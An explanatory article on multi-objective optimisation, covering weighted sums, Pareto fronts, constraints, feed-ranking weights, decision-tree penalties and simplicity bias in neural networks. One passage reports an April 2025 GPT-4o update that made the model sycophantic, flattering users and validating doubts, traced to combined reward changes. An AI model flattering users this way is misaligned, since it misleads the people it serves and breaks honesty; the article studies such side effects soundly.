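# Unexpected interactions between objectives that are optimised together

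## What it means to optimise several objectives at once

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for a good option when more than one quantity matters. A manufacturer wants a better product and a lower cost. The designer of a medical risk model wants correct predictions and a model that doctors can read, and the operator of a social media feed wants people to stay but does not want to show them abuse. Usually no single option is best on every quantity, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A less familiar difficulty is that a system pursuing two objectives together can behave in ways that nobody would predict from watching it pursue either one alone.

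### A decision tree and a feed

A decision tree is a predictive model that sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at an end point, the leaf. People can follow a tree with four leaves more easily than one with forty, but the larger tree can capture more detail. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, settle the matter with one formula. They look for the tree that minimises

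error rate + λ × number of leaves

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each leaf. In an invented example, one tree has 4 leaves and an error rate of 12%, and another has 12 leaves and an error rate of 9%. At λ = 0.01 the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 and the large one 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, so the small tree is better because its score is lower. At λ = 0.001 the scores are 0.124 and 0.102, so the large tree is better. The two trees tie at λ = 0.00375, where the penalty for the eight extra leaves equals the reduction in error of three percentage points. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) instead maximises accuracy minus λ times the number of leaves. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the same tree is best under both versions.

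The feed is a larger system with a similar core. When someone opens the For You timeline on X, the platform gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts how the user will engage with each, and filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced these stages through X's published code. They found that the filtering and ranking parts are the hardest to inspect, so outsiders know more about the system's structure than its settings. The ranking score multiplies each predicted action by a weight and adds up the results (a later section gives the formula). These weights change over time. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the weight for a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

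Safety can also be part of the ranking score. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and reported that most platforms gave substantial ranking weight to "quality" scores. A post's quality score, for example for toxicity or informativeness, is the same for every viewer.

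### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A quantity that designers build a system to raise or lower | The error rate of a decision tree |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly | Clicks, for enjoyment |
| Weight | The number that multiplies an objective before the addition; on a penalty, λ | 5.0 for a predicted reply on X |
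| Weighted sum | A single score: each objective times its weight, all added up | 2 × chance of a reply + 1 × chance of a like |
| Constraint | A limit that one objective must satisfy while the system optimises another | No post with an unsafe flag, however engaging |
| Regularisation | A penalty in training that favours simpler or smaller models | A charge of λ for every leaf |
| Pareto front | The set of options on which no objective can improve unless another gets worse | A 4-leaf tree belongs to it if every more accurate tree is larger and every smaller tree is less accurate |

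The Pareto front is defined in terms of dominance. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) defines one option as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The 4-leaf tree with 12% error dominates a 12-leaf tree with 13% error because it is both smaller and more accurate, so the larger tree can be rejected without weighting the objectives. Neither the 4-leaf tree nor the 12-leaf tree with 9% error dominates the other, so someone has to choose between them, and the chosen option is the trade-off point. If all the weights are positive, the option with the best weighted sum always lies on the front, but a front with dents has some points that no choice of weights will select.

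With a weight on safety, a post that is engaging enough can make up for any safety penalty, whereas a constraint excludes posts that violate it, however engaging they are. Karl and colleagues illustrate the choice with memory, where a user may want either the smallest possible model or just one that fits on the device. Many models that supposedly have one objective actually have two because, as Karl and colleagues also point out, ordinary regularised training already optimises a weighted sum of error and complexity.

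Proxies also cause problems, because a system optimises the proxy rather than the goal it stands for. Cunningham and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it.

### Trade-off, interaction, side effect

In an ordinary trade-off, more of one objective means less of the other. The two trees above show one, and anyone who has seen the front would expect it. An expected trade-off can also turn out not to exist. Arslan and colleagues note recent findings that readable models lose little or no accuracy in some applications. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning* (Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined an earlier experiment in which one network learned two digit-recognition tasks that were thought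 to compete. The network was capable enough that a single solution was best for both.

Some trade-offs are also temporary. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. Facebook did the reverse, removing quality terms from the ranking for some users. Their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. A team that stopped measuring after a month would have reported a trade-off between quality and engagement at both companies.

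Two objectives interact when the effect of pursuing one depends on how strongly the system pursues the other. *A/B Interactions*, a post from Microsoft's experimentation team, gives an example from advertising. One test turns the text of an advert red, and another turns its background red. Either change may work well alone, but together they make the advert unreadable.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) uses "interaction" more loosely, for any relation between two aims, including trade-offs. In one of its examples, training a model to resist adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool it) tends to raise accuracy when training data are scarce, because the extra demand acts as regularisation, and to lower accuracy when data are plentiful. This is an interaction only in the looser sense, because the effect depends on the amount of data and not on another objective.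 It would be an interaction in the narrow sense if a heavy penalty on complexity removed the benefit.

A side effect is a change in a quantity that none of the objectives covers. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A single objective can also produce a side effect. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that qualities such as being useful or supportive can each have unintended side effects. So a side effect need not involve an interaction between objectives, and an interaction can occur in a quantity that everyone is tracking.

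### Notation

Let x stand for an option: a tree, an ordering of posts, a trained language model. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the objectives, and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights. The system picks

x*(w) = the x that maximises Σ wᵢfᵢ(x)

where Σ means "add up over all the objectives". A quantity to keep low enters with a minus sign, so for the tree f₂ is minus the number of leaves and w₂ is λ. An observer then watches some outcome g of the chosen option, written g(x*(w)).

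It is important to distinguish g from the f's because they often differ. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "platforms maximise X" can refer to four levels, from the company's headline goals down to the terms in the ranking function. For example, the ranking function may include the predicted chance of a click (an f), while the company tracks how many people open the app each day (a g). g may also be something that no one at the company has thought to measure.

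The score is a sum, and no term in it multiplies one objective by another. The outcomes still need not add up, because x* is chosen from competing options. A post either gets a place in the feed or loses it to another post, and changing w₂ changes which posts are close enough to a place for w₁ to make a difference.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a feed can rank posts for engagement, for safety, for both or for neither, and the outcome g is the share of posts that report on a war. If it ranks for neither, both weights are zero and every possible feed gets the same score, so we assume that posts appear newest first.

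| | Safety weight off | Safety weight on |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement weight off | 10% | 9% |
| Engagement weight on | 14% | 4% |

Engagement alone adds 4 points, and safety alone takes away 1. If these effects added together, the combination would give 10 + 4 − 1 = 13%. It actually gives 4%, so the interaction is 4 − 13 = −9 points. This is the standard calculation for a factorial trial, a medical experiment that tests two treatments separately and together. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write it as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which here gives 4 − 14 − 9 + 10 = −9.

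Where could nine points go? Split the war posts, again with invented numbers, into graphic footage and sober reports.

| Share of the feed | Neither | Engagement alone | Safety alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic footage | 3% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| Sober reports | 7% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| All war posts | 10% | 14% | 9% | 4% |

Engagement ranking fills the feed with footage and replaces sober reports with livelier posts on other subjects. Safety ranking removes most of the footage and leaves the reports alone. When the two are combined, the feed loses footage because it is graphic and most of the reports because they are dull. The share of sober reports matches the prediction from the separate tests (7 − 5 + 1 = 3%). The interaction affects only the footage, where the predicted share was 3 + 9 − 2 = 10% and the actual share is 1%, because engagement ranking cannot raise posts that the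 safety weight keeps out.

Turning engagement on raises war coverage by 4 points when safety is off and lowers it by 5 points when safety is on. The average effect is minus half a point, so an analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that the engagement weight hardly affects news about the war. Walter and Belo similarly warn that in trials, even a small interaction can badly bias a comparison of averages.

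Two effects that combine without interaction on one scale will generally show an interaction on another. Suppose war coverage starts at 10%, and optimising for engagement multiplies it by 1.4 while optimising for safety multiplies it by 0.9. Adding the two changes in percentage points predicts 13% when both are optimised, and multiplying the ratios predicts 12.6%. A result of 12.6% would therefore count as a small interaction in percentage points and as none in ratios. A result of 4% is far from both predictions, so it would count as an interaction on either scale, but claims about interactions of half a percentage point deserve some suspicion.

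### Helpful, harmful, unexpected

Whether the −9 is good or bad depends on what the feed is for. Users who came to the feed to get away from the war will welcome the drop, but it could be dangerous for people who live near the front line and rely on the feed for news.

"Unexpected" is also relative to what testing each objective alone would show. *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (lukasvermeer.nl, 2023) defines an interaction this way, as a combined effect that differs from a linear combination of the separate effects. A team that had run all four versions of the invented feed would not be surprised by the 4%. But the number of versions doubles with each objective, reaching 1,024 for ten objectives that are each on or off, so it is natural to save work by testing changes one at a time.

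OpenAI worked that way before the GPT-4o update, testing many adjustments independently and then combining them into one model. Its early assessment was that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may together have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the company believes that the changes in aggregate weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This interaction is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. The separate tests did not measure sycophancy, so it is also possible that each change made the model slightly more sycophantic and the effects simply added up.

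Interactions may also be less common than such episodes suggest. Microsoft checked for them in four major products, each with hundreds of A/B tests a day (experiments that show different versions to random groups of users). It compared every pair of tests on every metric for one day per product. It found no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, it found them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric, and no change in those cases significantly helped one group and significantly harmed the other. Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed small interactions.

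That is good evidence about product tests, but it carries over poorly to weights in a single score. Most pairs of tests change unrelated parts of a product, such as the order of search results and the look of the page. An engagement weight and a safety weight act on the same ranking and compete for the same few top places, so they are much more like the red text on the red background.

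## How a weighted sum of objectives picks its answer

When an engagement weight and a safety weight act on the same ranking, the ratio between them sets how much engagement the system will give up for a gain in safety. If engagement has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 3, the system will give up at most three points of engagement for one point of safety. The weights alone don't determine how safe or engaging the feed will be, because that also depends on which posts are available.

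### Weights set a price, not an amount

Suppose the Pareto front is smooth, so the system can always trade a little of one objective for a little of the other. At the best point, no small move along the front raises the weighted sum, so the gain and the loss must cancel:

w₁ × (change in f₁) + w₂ × (change in f₂) = 0

At the chosen point, one more unit of f₁ therefore lowers f₂ by w₁/w₂ units. In an invented example, let E be engagement and S safety, and let the front be S = 100 − E²/100. The first points of engagement reduce safety very little, and each later point reduces it more. With equal weights, the system settles at E = 50 and S = 75, where the next point of engagement would lower safety by one point.

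Now suppose that better posts arrive and the front becomes S = 100 − E²/200. The weights are unchanged, but the best point is now E = 100 and S = 50, so safety has fallen by a third. The better posts would also have allowed E = 60 and S = 82, an improvement on both counts. The system chose E = 100 because each extra point of engagement now reduces safety by less than it did before.

Anyone who needs a particular level of safety has to search for the weight that produces it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how much computation the search can take when every attempt is a full training run. They wanted a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Starting from one penalty that was too weak and one that was too strong, they needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. In a second task, a classifier's average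 predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search between two neighbouring weights might have hit the target.

Evenly spaced weights also tend to give unevenly spaced outcomes. On the first invented front, with weights w on engagement and 1 − w on safety, increasing w from 0.1 to 0.2 raises engagement from about 6 to 12.5, while increasing it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises engagement from 50 to 75. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) addresses this by measuring the distances between the outcomes found so far and choosing the next weights to space the outcomes evenly.

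The number of weight settings to search grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each weight varies in steps of 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

### Units change the ranking

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. In a ranking, a score's influence depends on how much it varies from post to post, since adding the same amount to every post leaves the order unchanged. Suppose that the standard deviation of engagement scores is ten times that of safety scores and that the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, the total has a correlation of 0.995 with engagement and about 0.1 with safety, so the feed is in effect ranked by engagement, even if the designer thinks of the two objectives as equals.

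In an invented example, two posts have engagement scores on a scale from 0 to 10 and safety scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The first scores 7 for engagement and 0.1 for safety, and the second scores 5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are 7.1 and 5.9, so the less safe post wins. The safer post wins if the engagement scores are divided by 10 to put them on the same scale as safety, because the totals become 0.8 and 1.4.

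A common fix is to divide each score by its spread, but the spread depends on which posts are in the pool. When nearly all posts are equally safe, dividing by the spread makes trivial differences in safety large. Ramirez and colleagues also observe that a coefficient that works for one model or task may fail on another because the scales differ. For the same reason, X's published weight of 5.0 for a predicted reply means little unless we know how much the predicted chance of a reply varies between posts.

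The scale of each objective also matters during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss (an objective to keep low) fastest. When losses are added together, a loss with steeper gradients has more influence on that direction. Akhter and colleagues used a method that has no weights to set and searches at each step for a direction that lowers every loss. Even with this method, scaling the gradients to the same length spread the solutions more evenly along the front. A later section covers a related problem that arises when a language model learns different rewards at different speeds.

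### Compromises that no weights select

Changing the weights can fix a poor price or a mismatch of units. It cannot help when the wanted option lies in a dent in the front. Consider three invented options, with both objectives to be as high as possible:

- A scores (10, 0)
- B scores (4, 4)
- C scores (0, 10)

Suppose option A scores 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, B scores 4 on both, and C scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, A's weighted sum is 10w, B's is 4 and C's is 10(1 − w). Either A or C always scores at least 5, so the system never picks B. It picks C when w is below 0.5 and A when w is above 0.5. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore takes the first objective from 0 to 10 and the second from 10 to 0.

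A constraint can select B. If the second objective must be at least 4, only B and C qualify, and B is better on the first objective. The weighted sum would also select B if B's scores were high enough. At (6, 6), B would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6 and tie at those two values.

The dividing line runs straight from A to C through (5, 5), and B at (4, 4) lies below it. Tossing a coin between A and C gives (5, 5) on average, which beats B on both objectives. So a dent matters less where mixing is acceptable, as in a feed that can fill half its places one way and half another. It matters more for a hospital that has to adopt one decision tree, because it cannot adopt the average of two.

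The same idea explains a case in which weights do reach the whole front. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow. Jiang and colleagues consider a version common in training language models, which penalises the system for straying from a reference behaviour. They describe the system's behaviour, or policy, by how often it takes each action in each situation. The average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, so the front has no dents, and every point on it is best for some weights. Their argument assumes that the policy can give actions any probabilities. A real language model can produce only the behaviour that its network can represent, so the guarantee may not carry over in full.

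A weighted sum can still miss every compromise when there are many to choose from. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example in which x can be anything from 0 to π/2 (about 1.57), and the aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the right answer is x ≈ 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, the aim becomes to minimise cos x + λ sin x. For every λ below 1, the best x is π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every λ above 1, the best x is 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its worst value. No λ gives an answer between these two ends.

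### Where gradient descent comes to rest

In the discussion so far, the system has always found the option with the best weighted sum. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, because it moves downhill from its starting point and stops when it can go no lower.

In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Degrave and Korshunova (2021) use this to explain why the weights on losses are hard to tune. They trained a toy model on the sum of two losses, with a weight on the second. When the front had no dents, adjusting the weight moved the result smoothly from one end to the other. They then changed how the model's parameters affected its output, but kept the losses and the training method the same. The front now curved the opposite way. Whatever the weight, the results fell into two clusters, and in each cluster only one of the losses had been optimised.

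They picture training as a pebble rolling down a tilted sheet whose lower edge is the front. The weight changes the tilt. If the edge bulges downwards, every pebble ends up at the same lowest point, which moves a little when the tilt changes. If the edge arches upwards in the middle, a pebble rolls into one of the two corners, depending on where it started.

In the cosine example, the total cos x + λ sin x peaks between 0 and π/2, where tan x = λ. At λ = 0.5 the peak is at x ≈ 0.46. Training that starts to the left of the peak descends to x = 0, where the total is 1, and training that starts to the right descends to x = π/2, where the total is 0.5. If the starting points are spread evenly, about 30% of them end at 0, the worse of the two endpoints. At λ = 2 the peak is at x ≈ 1.11, and about 70% end at 0. Changing the weight changes how many starting points lead to each endpoint, but training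 never settles between them.

The result from a single starting point can also switch abruptly as λ changes, even away from λ = 1, where the two corners tie. Training that starts at x = 0.6 ends at π/2 when λ is 0.68 and at 0 when λ is 0.69. Raising the penalty's weight by 0.01 would take the penalty from having no effect on the result to determining it completely. Degrave and Korshunova expect most real fronts to mix bulges and dents, so that a small adjustment can move the result from one bulge to another. They add that researchers usually look at the total loss and rarely plot the two losses against each other, so they see erratic results and conclude that the weight needs more tuning.

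This account of what can happen is convincing, but it relies on a toy problem and on geometry that was already well known. It does not show how often dents are the cause when a real model is hard to tune.

### Is it really a dent?

Dents in the trade-off front may sometimes be harmless or absent. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can reach dents, using both to reduce bias in models trained on a standard census dataset. The two fronts looked similar, though the weighted sum needed more settings to cover its front.

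Akhter and colleagues trained neural networks to fit measurements and obey a physics equation at the same time. The fronts they found had no dents, and for one equation they confirmed this with a method that can find dents. An earlier study of such networks had reported dents, but it plotted the front on logarithmic axes, which can make a bulge look like a dent. It also used weighted sums, which cannot find points in a dent.

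That misreading combines two of the five pitfalls on their list: judging the shape of a front on the wrong scale, and using a method without knowing what it can find. The other three, which can also make a trade-off look different from what it is, are mistaking inferior options for the front, assuming a conflict that does not exist, and stopping training too early.

A conflict may come from the data or the model instead of the objectives. When the measurements were exact, fitting them and obeying the equation were nearly the same task, and the front for two simple equations shrank almost to a point. Random noise in the measurements created a trade-off, and more noise widened it. On a harder problem, the flow of a fluid heated from below, a small network showed a stronger conflict than a larger one. It would be sensible to try a larger network before choosing weights for such a system. The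 paper also suggests comparing the gradients of the two losses, since opposing gradients are a sign of conflict.

Unfinished training can also distort a front. In one experiment, the models looked finished after 400 passes through the data because progress had levelled off, but several were worse than others on both losses. Removing every model that another one dominates is an easy check, but it cannot reveal better models that training never reached.

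A gap between two results therefore has several possible causes, and trying weights in between can help distinguish them. If small changes in the weights move the result a long way along the front, finer steps will find points in the gap. If the result still jumps across the gap however small the steps, the front probably has a dent there. Constraining one objective to a level inside the gap should then find an option there, if one exists.

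### Products and worst cases

A designer who suspects a dent can combine the objectives in another way. The table applies several rules to the three invented options.

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights of 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A or C |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 | B |
| Product after adding 10 to every score | 200 | 196 | 200 | A or C |
| Smallest worst shortfall from (10, 10) | 10 | 6 | 10 | B |
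| Highest first objective, second at least 4 | excluded | 4 | 0 | B |
| Highest first objective, second at least 4.1 | excluded | excluded | 0 | C |

The shortfall rule is a form of Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an option by the objective on which it does worst. It can find options in dents, but Akhter and colleagues note that it is harder to solve than a sum, and that evenly spaced results are just as hard to get as with a sum.

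A product works like a sum whose weights keep changing. When f₁ and f₂ change slightly, their product changes by

f₂ × (change in f₁) + f₁ × (change in f₂)

so the weight on each objective is the current value of the other. As one objective falls behind, the weight on it grows relative to the weight on the other. The exchange rate is in percentages: a 1% gain in one objective makes up for a loss of about 1% in the other, whatever the units.

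In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) used the product of efficiency and equality to score whole rounds of a simulated game. Five agents gathered apples, which grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left nearby. The agents could also temporarily remove one another from the game. Efficiency was the total harvest per time step, and equality was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The researchers trained a model to predict which rounds would score higher, and each agent learned from the model's predictions. They tried training the model on all the agents' records combined and on each agent's record separately.

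When efficiency alone determined the score, the version with separate records became efficient while equality steadily fell. The fall in equality is a side effect in the previous section's sense, because the total harvest is the same however the agents divide it. When the score was efficiency × equality, equality dropped at first but ended high in both versions, and the paper reports no loss of efficiency.

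The study covers one game with five runs of each kind, and it did not test efficiency + equality. So it shows that putting equality into the objective helped, but not that multiplying was better than adding. The choice could matter, as an invented example shows. If two agents gather 10 apples each, their total is 20 and their equality is 1. If one gathers 21 and the other none, the total is 21 and the equality is 0.5. Adding the two measures favours the unequal pair by 21.5 to 21, while multiplying them favours the equal pair by 20 to 10.5. Counting the total in crates of 100 apples makes the sum favour the equal pair too, by 1.2 to 0.71, but does not change which pair the product favours.

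Products also have drawbacks. They need quantities that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, because shifting the zero point can change the answer, as the table shows. If both objectives start near zero, both weights are also near zero, and gradient descent makes little progress. A product can also miss compromises. Among (8, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 8), the middle option loses even if the designer weights the objectives differently by raising them to different powers. A product also doesn't guarantee a minimum for each objective, since an option at (100, 0.5) scores 50 and easily beats B.

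### Constraints

A constraint guarantees a minimum, at least on the data where the system enforces it. It sets this minimum in the objective's own units, so anyone can check whether the system meets it. Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a matter of accountability. A team that lowers a safety threshold has visibly relaxed a requirement, whereas it could call lowering a safety weight routine tuning.

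The common approach to training a model under a constraint keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight λ automatically. λ rises while the model violates the limit and falls when the model satisfies it with room to spare. The follow-up post *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) shows that this works well on a front without dents but cycles without settling on a front with one. When the model first meets the limit, λ is still large from the violation, so it pushes the model too far. By the time λ has dropped to zero, the model is drifting back towards the limit, and the cycle starts again.

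Their fix, from a 1988 paper by John Platt and Alan Barr, is to damp the swings. The designer chooses the strength of the damping, which affects how quickly training settles but not the point it settles at. With damping of this kind, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer to the cosine problem at every limit they tested.

On their 70% task, which did not need damping, they varied how fast λ adjusts, using the same 20 values they had tried as fixed weights. Fifteen of them hit the target, and accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest while meeting the limit. Adjusting λ made a training run about 5% longer on this task and under 2% longer on the task with half the parameters at zero, which is a small increase if it saves six further runs. But these are two modest experiments by advocates of the method, who acknowledge that it can oscillate or fail to settle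 in larger problems.

Constraints have other drawbacks. Someone has to choose a threshold, and for many quantities no level is clearly the right one. The system gets no credit for doing better than the threshold, even when a large improvement would barely worsen the other objectives. It also rejects an option that narrowly misses the threshold. In the table, raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 changes the choice from B to C, and the first objective falls from 4 to 0, so sudden switches can occur under constraints too. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints only for requirements that are not negotiable, and weights for softer preferences. They also warn that a model that meets a limit on its training data may still violate it on new cases, and that a penalty does not prevent this any better.

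## Accuracy plus simplicity in predictive models

A penalty on complexity makes a model smaller and can also change which patterns it uses. Suppose a classifier must distinguish water birds from land birds in photographs. Most water birds in the training data appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label well. But the background is a spurious pattern, because it misleads the classifier when a water bird is photographed on land. The bird's shape is reliable in both settings but harder to learn.

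A preference for simple models reinforces spurious patterns that are simpler than the reliable one and removes those that are more complicated. The same data can contain both kinds, so a penalty on complexity can be too weak as well as too strong.

### Measuring accuracy and simplicity in bits

The principle of minimum description length (MDL) treats learning as compression. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the photographs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a model, and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover every label. The best model, as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, define it, minimises

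bits to state the model + bits to state the data given the model

If the model assigns probability p to a label, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits at a probability of 90%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%. A more accurate model therefore shortens the part of the message that encodes the labels, but usually lengthens the part that describes the model.

Both objectives are now in bits, which avoids the mismatch of units described in the previous section. The result still depends on how the model is encoded. Abudy and colleagues write a network's parameters as fractions, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than 0.02234 (1117/50,000), although 0.02234 is the smaller number.

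Let L be the number of bits needed to describe a model. Let D be the average number of extra bits per label needed to encode the labels with that model rather than with a perfect model of the training data's source. Randomness in the labels adds the same number of bits for every model, so it drops out of the comparison. For N examples, the part of the total that differs between models is L + N × D.

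Now take a simple model with costs L₁ and D₁ and a more complex, more accurate one with costs L₂ and D₂. Their totals are equal when L₁ + N × D₁ = L₂ + N × D₂, which gives the crossing point

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

The simple model scores better on the combined objective when there are fewer than N* examples, and the complex model scores better when there are more. N* is larger when the models differ more in complexity and smaller when they differ more in accuracy.

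### An invented example with three models

Suppose there are three candidate models for classifying the birds. The spurious model uses the background and the robust model uses the bird's shape. The context-exploiting model uses small clues to identify which nature reserve a photograph comes from, then applies regularities that hold only in that reserve. It is the most accurate of the three on the training reserves, but it may fail at a new one.

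| Model | Model cost (bits) | Excess cost per label (bits) | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 50,000 examples | Total, 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 200 | 0.30 | 500 | 15,200 | 150,200 |
| Robust | 2,000 | 0.10 | 2,100 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Context-exploiting | 12,000 | 0.05 | 12,050 | 14,500 | 37,000 |

The robust model overtakes the spurious one at 1,800 / 0.20 = 9,000 examples. The context-exploiting model overtakes the robust one at 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000. Between those two numbers the robust model has the lowest total.

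A penalty weight λ on the model cost multiplies both crossing points by λ. With 50,000 examples, the robust model wins as long as 9,000λ is below 50,000 and 200,000λ is above it, so λ has to lie between 0.25 and about 5.6. At λ = 0.1 the context-exploiting model beats it by 3,700 bits to 5,200, and at λ = 10 the spurious model beats it by 17,000 to 25,000. (A later section covers how to choose λ in practice.)

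Accuracy alone would select the context-exploiting model, and simplicity alone would select the spurious one. Only the combination selects the robust model, a welcome result that neither objective would lead anyone to expect. The result is also lucky, because the score does not measure how a model performs in a new place.

Dividing the total by N gives the average excess loss plus λL/N, so the penalty on each bit of the model shrinks as the data grow. The decision-tree formula in the first section instead adds a fixed λ per leaf to an error rate, which is already an average. Collecting more data therefore does not change which of two trees scores better if their error rates stay the same.

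If the robust model took more than 9,640 bits to describe, no λ and no amount of data would select it, because it would lie in a dent in the front between the other two models. At 10,000 bits, for example, it would beat the spurious model only above 49,000 examples, but the context-exploiting model would already beat the robust model above 40,000.

### A preference that nobody added

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns even when the loss contains no penalty on complexity. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and for years they mainly credited it with keeping large networks from memorising their training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) suggested that it can also be harmful. The researchers built datasets in which several patterns of differing complexity predicted the label. They measured complexity by the number of straight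 pieces in the boundary between the classes.

In one dataset, each image in the first class showed a handwritten 0 above a car, and each image in the second showed a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Shuffling the digits among the test images lowered the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect, which showed that the networks used only the digits.

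A second experiment used 50 numerical features. The simplest could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the other 49 could predict all of them through a more complicated boundary. The networks still used the simplest feature, so the bias reduced accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on adversarial examples, did not fix the problem. Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to expose the bias, and they only conjectured that it is equally extreme elsewhere.

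### Coloured digits

The crossing-point formula suggests that a network should abandon a simple pattern once it has enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this with small images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and each image could contain three clues:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, apart from any noise that the researchers added.
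- The colour depended on the label and on which of two environments the image belonged to. In one environment low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were the opposite way round.
- The watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge, came from a bank of random patterns belonging to one environment. A network that memorised the patterns could tell the environment and therefore what the colour meant.

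Scenario A had no watermark, and its simple pattern, colour, was the unreliable one. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, while shape predicted all of them. Relying on colour leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. According to the theory, a network will rely on colour while data are scarce and switch to shape when there are more.

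In Scenario B, the unreliable pattern was the complex one. The environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them, leaving about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Colour matched the labels as they stood after the flipping, so colour and watermark together could predict every label, but only if the network memorised 100 patterns. The theory predicts that the network will rely mainly on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switch to the watermark with more data.

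To predict where each switch would occur, Marty and colleagues needed to measure the complexity of each pattern. They trained networks on images in which they had shuffled every clue except one, using larger and larger training sets. At each size, they measured how many bits the network needed to encode labels it had not yet seen. The pattern's complexity, called the model cost, is the sum of the extra bits needed before the network has finished learning. By this measure, a pattern is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

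They then trained networks on the full images. To measure how much a network relied on each clue, they shuffled that clue alone across the test set and recorded the drop in accuracy. The observed switch was the training set size at which the drop for one clue overtook the drop for another.

The networks switched in the predicted order in both scenarios. In Scenario A, adding noise to the colours made the networks stop using colour earlier. In Scenario B, the networks switched to the watermark earlier when the shapes were noisier and later when the bank of watermarks was larger. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal.

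The match is very close, but the two quantities are not fully independent, because the prediction uses how fast the same kind of network learns each pattern alone. The experiment therefore shows that these speeds predict which pattern wins when the patterns compete. It is weaker evidence that networks in general minimise a description length.

The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features. It predicts sudden switches, but the real networks switched gradually and used a mix of the two clues near the crossing point. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real tasks often overlap and predict the label only partly, so there may be no single dominant pattern. They used only small images and a network with two hidden layers because measuring model complexity requires training many networks from scratch.

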